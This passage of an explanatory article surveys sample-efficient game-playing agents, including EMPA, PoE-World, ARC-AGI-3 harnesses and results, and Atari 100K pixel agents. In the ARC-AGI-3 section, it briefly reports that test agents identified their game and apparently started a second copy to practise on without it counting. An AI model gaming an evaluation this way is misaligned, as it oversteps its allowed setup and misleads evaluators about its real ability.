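- A player who has the key can go through the door and win.

With ten object types, VGDL allows more than 3.6 × 10³⁷ games. EMPA avoids searching them one by one because it learns each type's movement separately from the effects of contact. Suppose a red block moves one cell to the right three times in a row. If red blocks always move right, the chance of seeing this is 1. If they choose at random each time between staying put and moving in one of four directions, it is (1/5)³ = 1/125. If these are the only two explanations and both were equally likely at the start, the random explanation now has a probability of 1/126, or less than 1%.

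EMPA assumes that the same two types of object always affect each other in the same way when they collide, so one collision is usually enough to learn the rule. The 2018 agent from the collecting game had to learn separately for each direction that a bad object is bad. If a later collision contradicts a rule, EMPA adds a condition to it, for example that a door blocks the player unless the player has a key.

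EMPA also plans its own experiments. It sets a goal of bringing together two types of object that it has not yet observed touching, and plans a route to do so. When the player picks something up, EMPA tests the contacts again, since holding a key, for example, may change what happens when the player touches a door. The planner simulates moves using the most probable description of the game. It favours states that win, states that make progress towards a win, such as those with one diamond fewer left to collect, and states in which the player is closer to the next diamond.

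### Ninety games against 300 people

Tsividis and colleagues tested EMPA on 90 simple games with four to six levels each. They started from 27 games, 17 of them from a competition for game-playing programs, and made between one and four variants of each. Three hundred people also played, with 20 per game. Every object appeared as a plain coloured block, and the colours changed from player to player, so nobody could recognise a key and guess that it opens a door.

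The measure of learning efficiency was

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{levels won}}{\text{levels in the game}} \times \frac{\text{levels won}}{\text{steps taken}}$$

An agent that wins all five levels in 1,000 steps scores 1 × 5/1,000 = 0.005. One that wins two of the five in 250,000 steps scores 0.4 × 2/250,000 = 0.0000032, about 1,600 times less.

EMPA's efficiency was between a tenth and ten times that of people in 79 of the 90 games, and it beat them in about two thirds. Double DQN, a successor of DQN, was more than 100 times less efficient than people in 67 games and more than 10,000 times less efficient in 22. Rainbow, which combines several improvements to DQN, did no better on average. In one game, the player must fetch a key and reach an exit while avoiding fast creatures. People and EMPA could win every level within 500 steps. Double DQN took 100,000 steps to win four levels and hadn't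 won the fifth after a million.

These gaps don't measure the value of symbols alone, because the deep RL agents learned from images without any prior knowledge. People usually finished within 1,000 actions, and at that point Double DQN was still choosing almost all its actions at random. Tsividis and colleagues say they don't regard these agents as a baseline for EMPA.

Replacing EMPA's planned experiments with occasional random moves made it fail in about as many games as Double DQN, although it still learned symbolic rules and planned with them. Random moves rarely push three boxes into three holes, so this version never encountered the events that would have taught it how to win. Removing the planner's intermediate goals also made EMPA fail in many games.

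EMPA started with a lot of built-in information about the games. The games were written in VGDL, so the right description was always among those EMPA could consider. It was given the identity of the object it controlled and of the walls. It chose among 14 possible effects of contact and assumed that a game ends when the number of some type of object reaches zero. Tsividis and colleagues leave open whether the approach would work in environments that fit its assumptions less well.

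*Synthesizing world models for bilevel planning* (2025) drops the restriction to VGDL. Its agent, TheoryCoder, has a language model write the rules in Python and revise them when their predictions fail. One planner chooses a sequence of abstract steps, and another turns each step into moves. People wrote TheoryCoder's abstract steps by hand. *Learning Abstractions for Hierarchical Planning in Program-Synthesis Agents* (2026) extends the system so that the agent can learn them.

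### Hundreds of small programs

In WorldCoder (Hao Tang, Darren Key and Kevin Ellis, 2024), a language model writes one Python program for the whole game and repairs it until it reproduces the recorded play. Planning then takes little compute, because running the program requires no further calls to the language model (*Agentic Large Language Models*, 2026). But a single program gets harder to write as the game gets more complicated. *PoE-World* (Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues, 2025) splits the task into hundreds of small programs, each of which predicts one effect. PoE stands for "product of experts", and the experts are the small programs.

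Learning starts from a recording of less than a minute of play. OCAtari, the package that reads objects from the console's memory, lists the objects in each frame and their speeds. The system describes a few frames in words to a language model, GPT-4o, and asks for possible causes of each change. GPT-4o then turns each cause into a short function. One of the rules it wrote for Montezuma's Revenge looks like this in simplified form:

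```python
if action == "NOOP":                  # no button pressed
    for player in players:
        for belt in conveyor_belts:
            if player.stands_on(belt):
                player.velocity_x = -1    # the belt carries the player left
```

A rule can also cover several frames. The rule for jumping right sets the player's vertical speed to −6, −7, −4, 0, 2, 6 and 9 in the next seven frames. Negative speeds are upward, and the seven speeds add up to zero, so the player lands at the height where the jump began.

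### How a wrong rule loses its influence

Many proposed causes are wrong. Suppose the player touches a ladder and some unidentified object at the same moment and starts to climb at speed −4. GPT-4o may write one rule that blames the ladder and another that blames the object. PoE-World keeps both at first and gives each rule i a weight θᵢ. The probability of the next observation o, given the history h of play so far, is

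$$p(o \mid h) \propto \prod_i p_i(o \mid h)^{\theta_i}$$

Each rule's prediction pᵢ puts most of the probability on the value the rule sets and spreads the rest over the others. If a rule's condition doesn't apply, its prediction gives all values equal probability and so has no effect.

Suppose the player stands still next to the unidentified object, away from any ladder. The wrong rule predicts a speed of −4, and a correct rule for standing still predicts 0. Suppose also that there are three possible speeds, and that each rule gives 80% probability to the speed it predicts and 10% to each of the other two.

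| Vertical speed | Wrong rule | Correct rule | Combined, both weights 1 | Combined, wrong rule's weight 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 (climbs) | 80% | 10% | 47% | 12% |
| 0 (stays) | 10% | 80% | 47% | 78% |
| +4 (falls) | 10% | 10% | 6% | 10% |

The player stayed, so lowering the wrong rule's weight raises the probability of that outcome from 47% to 78%. An optimiser adjusts all the weights to make the recorded play as probable as possible, with a penalty on large weights, and the program deletes rules whose weight falls below 0.01. The program repeats this process whenever the agent has collected more play.

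In PoE-World, a single contradiction doesn't eliminate a rule, whereas it did in the reimplementation of Schema Networks. Rules can also list several possible values, so PoE-World can describe an enemy that turns left half the time.

The combined predictions are still imprecise. In frames from random play of Montezuma's Revenge, PoE-World correctly predicted the complete list of objects in the next frame only 31% of the time, and WorldCoder 10%. PoE-World therefore also learns constraints that rule out impossible scenes, such as a player whose feet are not level with the top of the conveyor belt underneath.

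### Planning from contact to contact

Reaching the key in the first room of Montezuma's Revenge takes at least 100 moves with eight possible actions each, so there are 8¹⁰⁰ sequences to search. PoE-World's planner first simplifies the room into a network of contacts, such as "on the middle platform" or "on the rope". For each pair of contacts, it uses the learned model to search for a short sequence of moves that takes the player from one to the other, and links them if it finds one. It then looks for the shortest chain of links that ends at the key.

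The agent replans when the game doesn't go as predicted. If a link turns out not to exist, the program updates the model, deletes the link and looks for another chain.

### Pong and Montezuma's Revenge

Piriyakulkij and colleagues compared PoE-World with other agents on Pong, Montezuma's Revenge, and altered versions of both. The altered Pong has three balls and three opponents. The altered Montezuma's Revenge stacks three copies of the room's lower part, with ladders between them and skulls to jump over. PoE-World and WorldCoder used the same planner and learned from a demonstration of under 1,000 frames and at most 3,000 further steps. They received no new demonstration for the altered games. The Montezuma's Revenge demonstration earned no points. For each altered game, PPO started from a network already trained for 20 million steps on the original.

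| Average score | Pong | Altered Pong | Montezuma's Revenge | Altered Montezuma's Revenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random play | −20.7 | −20.0 | 0 | 0 |
| PPO, 100,000 steps | −21.0 | −18.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Language model choosing each move | −20.0 | −20.7 | 0 | 0 |
| WorldCoder | −17.0 | −19.0 | 0 | 0 |
| PoE-World | −12.3 | −13.7 | 100 | 100 |
| PPO, 20 million steps | 17.0 | 1.3 | 0 | 0 |

PPO needed more than a million steps to overtake PoE-World at Pong, about 250 times as much play as PoE-World had. But PoE-World played poorly, losing by about 21 to 9. In Montezuma's Revenge, PoE-World scored its 100 points by fetching the key. SDRL, which scheduled hand-defined subtasks, needed far more play to fetch the key, but it also went on to open the door.

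The perfect score of 100 also leaves out failed tries. Piriyakulkij and colleagues ran the planner three times on each learned model and counted the repeats as part of training. Five of nine individual tries reached the key in the original game, and four of nine did in the altered one. Without the constraints, only two of nine succeeded in each game.

WorldCoder used the same objects and planner as PoE-World, so its failure shows what PoE-World's small programs contribute. WorldCoder's program for Montezuma's Revenge let the player fly around the room. It had under 100 lines, compared with more than 4,000 for PoE-World.

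The learned rules can also help an ordinary deep RL agent. PPO took about a million steps of Pong to do better than random play, but only 200,000 when it had first trained inside PoE-World's model.

### What the language model already knew

GPT-4o's training data certainly covered Pong and Montezuma's Revenge, as well as what ladders, ropes and conveyor belts do. The object lists contain these names, so the model can use that prior knowledge. The altered games have new layouts but the same kinds of object, so they don't remove this advantage. Replacing the names with arbitrary ones, as EMPA's coloured blocks did for human players, would measure it, but Piriyakulkij and colleagues don't report such a test.

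Prior knowledge was not enough to play well, since the language model that chose each move directly scored about the same as random play. Prior knowledge can also introduce false rules, as when WorldCoder's program for Montezuma's Revenge let the player fire bullets, which don't exist in the game.

PoE-World also gets help from its object lists. OCAtari made too many errors for PoE-World, so the researchers corrected it by hand for each of the two games, including the exact object edges that determine contact. They considered this infeasible for the full set of Atari games. PoE-World is therefore efficient at learning rules once people have done the work of defining the objects.

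### ARC-AGI-3: unfamiliar games without an object list

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, reduces both kinds of help. Its games are new and abstract. The agent receives a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and a set of possible actions, but no description of the objects, rules or goal. The benchmark has 25 public games with 183 levels in total, and the foundation withholds other games for official scoring.

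The benchmark counts actions, so it measures sample efficiency directly. For each completed level, *Algebraic World Model* (2026) gives the score as the squared ratio of a human baseline's actions to the agent's. The baseline is the median number of actions among first-time players who completed the level. If the baseline is 20 actions and the agent takes 40, the agent scores (20/40)² = 25%. According to *VISTA* (2026), each level's score is capped at 115%, unfinished levels score zero, and later levels count for more.

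Language models did very badly at first. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* (May 2026) reports scores of 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. In the 160 replays analyzed, the models often correctly noticed what an action did but drew the wrong conclusion about how the game worked.

Part of the difficulty lay in reading the grid. *DiG-bench* (2026) rewrote the logic of five public games as short strings of text, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro cleared every level without being told the rules. The rewritten games only approximate the originals, because some of the puzzles are spatial, but the result suggests that this model could find the rules when given symbols instead of a grid.

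### Do programs beat notes?

Several teams had the model write each game's rules as a program. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Schema, a system unrelated to Schema Networks that checks the program against everything observed so far and plans inside it. With GPT-5.6 Sol, Schema scored 95.35% on the public games, compared with 13.33% for the same model in the official set-up. The comparison slightly favours Schema, because the team replayed games that scored below 80 with more reasoning effort and kept the better result.

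A large gain like this could come from the program or from everything else that such a system adds, such as files, tools and a longer memory. Sergey Rodionov separated them. Rodionov (2026), in *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*, had presented an agent that wrote a Python model of each game and scored 58.12%. Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, then compared four versions of a simpler agent on the 25 public games:

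- The text version describes the rules in a text file.
- The program version must also maintain a runnable model of the game.
- The simplification version also receives regular requests to replace special cases with general rules.
- The verification version also gets ready-made templates and tools, and has to reproduce every recorded frame exactly, cell by cell.

| Model and reasoning effort | Text | Program | Simplification | Verification |
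|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2 | 33.5 | 30.6 | 39.2 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7 | 44.7 | 53.1 | 53.7 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9 | 51.2 | 58.4 | 65.6 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5 | 69.7 | 73.1 | 74.8 |

Requiring a program without verification helped in only one of four settings. It hurt performance with GPT-5.5, probably because writing a simulator took effort away from solving the game. The verification version always scored highest, sometimes narrowly, and used 1.8 to 3.3 times as many price-weighted tokens as the text version. A better model or more reasoning usually made a bigger difference than the choice of version. Each version played each game only once per setting, and scores on individual games varied a lot. For example, the verification version scored 4.8 on one game with the strongest setting and 100 with a weaker one.

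With GPT-5.6 Sol, the text version scored 92.3 and 96.0 at two levels of effort, and the verification version scored 99.0 and 98.8. So most of the improvement over the 13.33% in the official set-up is possible without a permanent program. Part of the improvement comes from memory. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the model's score tripled when it could keep its earlier reasoning and condense long conversations.

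The text version still used symbols and code, since its notes described objects and rules and it could write temporary scripts at any time. This may be why Rodionov found a smaller benefit from programs than did *Schema* (2026), the paper on Zeng and colleagues' system, where a version with a prose model scored only 58.8. *Schema* also separates the effect of the model from that of planning. On one game level, an agent without a planner had a program that passed all 252 checks against past observations, but it worked out its route by hand and took 233 actions, while the full system took 65.

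### Where the scores stand now

The strongest models no longer need such systems. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model scored 99.9% on the games held back from the public when its reasoning was preserved between steps. At its highest reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. By November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed 100% for GPT-6.2, 99.09% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72% for Claude Fable 5.2.

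When GPT-6 Astra could carry forward only its notes, it invented, unprompted, a symbolic shorthand for the positions of objects, the state of mechanisms and the steps of its plans, but it scored at most 62.7%. It scored 99.9% in the set-up that preserves hidden reasoning, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether it used a similar shorthand there.

Explicit programs now match these scores but don't exceed them by much, because the scores are already near the maximum. On the public games, *Algebraic World Model* scored 99.9 with Claude Opus 5 and 742 small executable concepts, compared with 100.0 for GPT-6 Astra. *Memento 3* (2026) describes an agent that cleared all 25 games in 7,518 actions, 44% of the human total.

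External rules and code probably matter more for weaker models. Many smaller models on ARC Prize's November list scored below 11%. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) reports a score of 75.56 on a competition's public leaderboard, reached with a compressed open model on one graphics processor in nine hours. The agent tests guesses about a game's rules with a few actions at a time, and keeps confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts in files. Frieder credits the result to many design and training choices together, so the files' share of the gain is unknown.

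GPT-5.5 and its successors may still be familiar with the public games, which came out before they did. Rodionov removed the benchmark's name and blocked web access after earlier test agents had identified their game and, apparently, started a second copy to practise on without it counting. The official scores on the withheld games are better protected, but even there a model has general knowledge of how games tend to work, which a deep RL agent starting from random weights lacks.

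### Noise and the cost of thinking

ARC-AGI-3 games are deterministic and their grids are exact. Rodionov's verification depends on this, because a program can't reproduce every cell of a noisy camera image. EMPA also assumes predictable contacts. PoE-World allows for random events but not for detection errors. If the detector misses a ladder while the player is climbing it, the system may learn a climbing rule that leaves out the ladder.

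These agents also use more computing in order to play less. EMPA could spend up to 24 hours planning in each game. PoE-World took about eight hours and up to $20 of language-model use to learn a model, then planned for up to a day, sometimes on 100 processor cores. Rodionov's agents typically took four to six hours per game. *Tycho* (2026), an agent that can choose whether to write a program, scored 100% on the public games at a cost of $2,986, or about $119 per game, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*. ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 per game before bonuses.

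Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how easily an agent can gather experience. A simulated Atari game runs quickly and takes little compute, especially in the versions rewritten at Darmstadt, so PPO can overtake PoE-World at Pong long before PoE-World has finished learning the rules. A robot can't speed up its practice this way, so saving steps matters much more, but its camera doesn't provide the exact objects and repeatable events that these programs have relied on.

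## Two hours of Atari: how far pixel agents get without symbols

After 100,000 steps of training, PPO lost every point of Pong in the PoE-World experiments. But PPO needs a lot of experience to learn, and other agents that see only pixels win the game after the same amount of play. EfficientZero V2, for example, wins by an average of 20.8 points out of a possible 21. Researchers developed these agents for the Atari 100K benchmark, and their scores are the strongest evidence that an agent can learn from little experience without symbols.

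### Why two hours seemed too short

Łukasz Kaiser and colleagues introduced the benchmark in 2020. The agent makes 100,000 decisions in each of 26 games. Each decision lasts four frames, so the agent plays 400,000 frames per game, or 111 minutes at normal speed. According to *Observation-Grounded Self-Predictive Reinforcement Learning for Visual Continuous Control* (2026), the agent usually sees the last four frames in grey, shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels. The professional tester who set the human reference scores had about two hours of practice.

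DQN had trained on 200 million frames, about 500 times as many as two hours of play provides. People bring common-sense priors to a new game, and Garnelo and colleagues wanted to build such priors into agents. Kaiser's agent, SimPLe, learned to predict the next images and practised on its predictions. Its median score across the games was 14% of the human score.

### Getting more out of the same play

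The first gains came from changing the images. DrQ, which Ilya Kostrikov and colleagues published in 2020, shifts each stored image by a few random pixels whenever the network trains on it. With shifts of up to four pixels in each direction, one image becomes 9 × 9 = 81 versions with the same correct action. The network learns to ignore small shifts, whereas an agent that is given relative positions ignores shifts of any size by construction. CURL, also from 2020, trains the network to recognise two random crops as parts of the same image.

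Self-prediction gives the network something to learn at every step, even when there is no reward. In SPR (2021), one network turns the image into a list of numbers, its features, and another predicts from these and the chosen actions what the features will be a few steps later. The training loss is

$$\text{loss} = -\frac{\hat z \cdot z}{\lVert \hat z\rVert\,\lVert z\rVert}$$

where ẑ is the prediction and z the features the network computes when the later image arrives. If the prediction is (3, 4) and the features are (4, 3), the loss is −24/25 = −0.96, and a perfect match gives −1. The network never has to redraw the image, so it can leave out details that are hard to predict. It could also cheat by giving every image the same features, so the program treats z as a fixed target and adjusts only the prediction.

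EfficientZero (2021) plans with features of this kind. It learns to predict the next features and the reward from the current features and an action. Before each move, it searches through sequences of imagined actions without generating images. According to *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021), it was the first agent to beat the human reference on both mean (1.90) and median (1.16) after two hours of play. Planning alone was not enough. MuZero, which EfficientZero extends, uses the same kind of search without self-prediction, and its mean was only 0.56.

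BBF, introduced in *Bigger, Better, Faster* (Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2023), reached a similar level without planning. It uses a much larger network and trains it eight times per decision, whereas DQN trains once every four decisions. Two hours of play therefore produced 800,000 updates instead of 25,000.

So many updates on so little data usually make a network fit its earliest experience too closely. BBF therefore resets its last layers to random values every 40,000 updates and moves the earlier ones halfway towards random values. It keeps the stored experience through each reset, so the network can relearn from all of it. BBF also gives distant rewards more weight as it trains, by raising its discount factor from 0.97 to 0.997. A reward 100 steps away counts for 5% of its value at the start of this range and 74% at the end.

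Murphy ranks the larger network as BBF's most important ingredient and the extra updates as the second. However, in *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, a version of BBF with about five times as many parameters scored lower than the ordinary one, with an IQM of 0.72 against 0.84. Five BBF networks that averaged their value estimates scored 0.96 but took about eight times as much computation. All three agents made only two training updates per decision.

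### The scores since 2019

Schwarzer and colleagues compiled the figures for the agents up to BBF. The later figures come from *EfficientZero V2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024), *From Observations to Events* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) and *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

| Agent | Main idea | IQM | Median | Mean |
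|---|---|---|---|---|
| DER (2019) | older agent with new settings | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.35 |
| DrQ (2020), retuned | shifted images | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.47 |
| SPR (2021) | self-prediction | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.62 |
| EfficientZero (2021) | planning and self-prediction | 1.02 | 1.12 | 1.95 |
| SR-SPR (2023) | resets and more updates | 0.63 | 0.69 | 1.27 |
| BBF (2023) | larger network | 1.05 | 0.92 | 2.25 |
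| EfficientZero V2 (2024) | better search | – | 1.29 | 2.43 |
| EASimulus (January 2026) | predicting visual events | 1.00 | 0.77 | 1.82 |
| Chen and colleagues' agent (August 2026) | several networks, selective resets | 1.07 | 1.05 | 1.80 |

None of these agents receives a list of objects, though EASimulus comes closest to having built-in structure. A program marks the pixels that change unexpectedly, and the world model learns to predict these marks along with the image. This focuses the model on moving things, much as an object list would, but without human labels.

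The best pixel agents have hardly improved in interquartile mean (IQM) score since 2021, but they now need much less compute. EfficientZero needed four GPUs and about 512 CPU cores for 8.5 hours per game, while BBF needs half a GPU and one CPU core for 10 hours.

The averages also hide games in which these agents play very badly. EfficientZero V2 beat the human reference in 15 of the 26 games, but it never crossed the road in Freeway, and in Seaquest it scored 1,974 points against the human's 42,055. The benchmark leaves out games that require a lot of exploration or memory, such as Montezuma's Revenge, where a symbolic planner found the key and the door, so we can learn little from its scores about the value of symbols that track progress. However, the choice of games does not seem to have inflated BBF's results. On the 29 Atari games outside the benchmark, which are harder, BBF still roughly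 matched DQN, which trained on 500 times as much play.

ORBiT, the transformer with relative positions, received nearly perfect object lists and reached an IQM of 1.10 after 40 million frames, 100 times the benchmark's limit. Its score is not directly comparable with the scores above because the sets of games differ, but the comparison suggests that the learning algorithm matters more than the input. ORBiT learned with PPO, which discards its experience after each round of updates, while BBF trains on the same experience repeatedly.

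### Pixels against the true state

The Atari benchmark has no version that gives agents the exact positions of everything on the screen. The DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated robots and simple machines, can give an agent either camera images or the true state (exact positions, angles and speeds). The true state is the same kind of information as an object list with perfect coordinates, so the performance gap between agents given the state and agents given images shows how much an agent loses by having to extract that information from images.

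Wang and colleagues compared agents on 20 of these tasks, where the maximum score is 1,000. SAC, a standard algorithm for continuous actions, received the true state, while CURL and DrQ-v2 (a successor of DrQ) received images. Agents with images got 100,000 or 200,000 steps, depending on the task, which was twice as many as agents with the true state.

| Task | SAC, state | CURL, images | DrQ-v2, images | EfficientZero V2, state | EfficientZero V2, images |
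|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a pole on a cart | 998 | 963 | 966 | 947 | 912 |
| Catch a ball in a cup | 950 | 932 | 468 | 970 | 955 |
| Spin an object with a finger | 900 | 850 | 459 | 837 | 928 |
| Reach a small target | 647 | 113 | 203 | 795 | 962 |
| Walk on four legs | 238 | 132 | 312 | 926 | 433 |
| Average of all 20 tasks | 552 | 437 | 410 | 723 | 726 |

CURL came within a few per cent of the agent given the true state on some of the easy tasks, but was far behind on others, such as reaching a small target. The pixel version of EfficientZero V2 closed the gap on average, but it needed twice the experience. The state version still scored higher in 13 of the 20 tasks, and more than twice as high at making a four-legged robot walk. Giving an agent the true state therefore saves experience, but by a much smaller factor than the 100-fold differences between old and new pixel agents.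 Each result comes from three training runs, so the results on single tasks could easily reverse.

### Discrete codes are not symbols

Some of the pixel agents store the world in discrete form. DreamerV3 and a similar agent, STORM, train their policies on play simulated by a learned world model. A network turns each image into a code of 32 numbers, such as (17, 4, 29, …). Each number labels one of 32 options, so there are 32³² possible codes, about 10⁴⁸.

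Discrete codes help because a world model has to predict from its own predictions. Suppose a model represents the ball's position as a continuous number and misses by 0.02 in the same direction at every step. After 15 steps it is off by 0.3. If it instead chooses among 32 options and picks the right one, it carries no error into the next step. *Object-Centric World Models from Few-Shot Annotations for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Jelley and colleagues, 2025) gives this reason for using discrete codes.

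A code of this kind is no more symbolic than the bytes of a photo file, which are also discrete. In the toy paddle game, moving the ball one column changes one entry of the object list, whatever the paddle is doing. In a learned code, the same move might change the third, eleventh and thirtieth choices, or different ones if the paddle were elsewhere. Because training doesn't tie any choice to the ball, no one can write a rule about balls in terms of the code, or delete one object from it the way Delfosse and colleagues deleted the opponent in Pong.

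A world model's representations also don't have to be discrete. Kim (2026) notes in *Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models* that the first Dreamer used continuous numbers, the second and third used discrete codes, and the fourth went back to continuous numbers.

### Adding objects to a pixel agent

Zhang and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether objects would help such an agent. They suspected that STORM wastes its capacity on backgrounds. Its world model learns to redraw each image at 64 by 64 pixels with as little error as possible. A two-by-two-pixel ball covers 4 of the 4,096 pixels, so a model can leave it out and still have a very small error.

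The OC-STORM agent keeps the image and adds a description of each important object. A person marks the objects, such as the two paddles and the ball in Pong, in about 6 to 12 frames. Cutie, a network pre-trained to follow objects through videos, then finds them in every frame and produces a list of 2,048 numbers for each object. The world model turns these lists into discrete codes and predicts how the objects and the image will change together.

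| Human-normalised score | STORM | OC-STORM |
|---|---|---|
| 13 games in which the vision networks track all relevant objects | 148% | 186% |
| The other 13 games | 81% | 83% |
| Mean of all 26 | 114% | 135% |
| Median of all 26 | 42.5% | 43.8% |

OC-STORM scored higher in 18 games, lower in seven and the same in one. It improved in 11 of the 13 games with trackable objects, including Pong (18 to 21), Boxing (81 to 92) and Road Runner (14,841 to 20,482). In the other 13, it improved in seven and got worse in five. The largest loss was in Hero, where the score fell from 11,434 to 6,441.

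More than half of the rise in the mean comes from one game, Krull, where the score rose from 6,522 to 9,715. The human reference score for Krull is only about 1,070 points above random play, so the improvement is about three times the gap between human and random play. The median barely moved. An IQM calculated from each game's average score rose from about 0.63 to 0.70, a real but modest gain.

Zhang and colleagues explain that the gain depends on the game because Cutie can lose track when a scene contains several identical objects, and because a list of objects can't describe walls or open paths. They therefore had to keep the image. The format of the object input also matters. When they gave STORM the outlines of the objects instead of the number lists, its mean fell to 107%, below that of STORM without objects. The number lists also raised DreamerV3's mean from 107% to 119%.

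The STORM baseline is fair but not the strongest. *Mixture-of-World Models* (2026) reports the same 114.2% from a rerun of STORM with the official code, but Chen and colleagues list STORM at a mean of 127% and a median of 58%. Against those figures, OC-STORM's mean is only eight points higher and its median is lower. Even with object labels, OC-STORM is not the best agent of its kind. DIAMOND, a world model that predicts detailed images and gets no object labels, has a mean of 146%, although it takes about 15 times as much computing. EfficientZero V2 and BBF score far higher than either.

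Objects were more useful in Hollow Knight, a 2017 video game with detailed, moving backgrounds. STORM redrew the scenery accurately but left out the player and the enemy. After 100,000 decisions, or about three hours of play, the agents fought 60 test battles against each of six bosses. OC-STORM won 48% of its battles against one boss and 100% against another, compared with 5% and 67% for STORM. Against a third, it won less often than STORM (55% versus 70%), although it landed more hits. Neither agent beat the hardest boss after this much training. Atari may therefore understate what objects can add, because its graphics are plain enough for a pixel agent to learn to see small objects without help.

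### The same games for training and scoring

Atari 100K tests agents on the same games and layouts they trained on, as Chen and colleagues point out, so it measures how fast an agent learns a game but not how well it copes with changes. An agent that relied on a shortcut, like the Pong players that followed the opponent's paddle, would not be penalised on this benchmark. Schwarzer and colleagues did rule out the simplest form of memorising, in which an agent replays a fixed sequence of moves. BBF's scores hardly changed when the game ignored a quarter of its choices and repeated the previous action instead.

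Other benchmarks test agents on levels they did not see in training. In Procgen, for example, a program generates new levels for each game. Chen and colleagues trained their agent on 200 levels per game and tested it on others. Its IQM was 0.39 and PPO's was 0.27, on a scale where 1 is the best possible score. The agent trained for 25 million steps, 250 times as many as in Atari 100K, so the result does not show that it can learn robust behaviour from little play.

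Peng and colleagues trained agents on control tasks in a fixed setting, then tested them with random colours and background videos while keeping the rules of the tasks the same. DreamerV3 scored 45% higher with event prediction than without it, so pixel agents can become more robust to changes in appearance without symbols.
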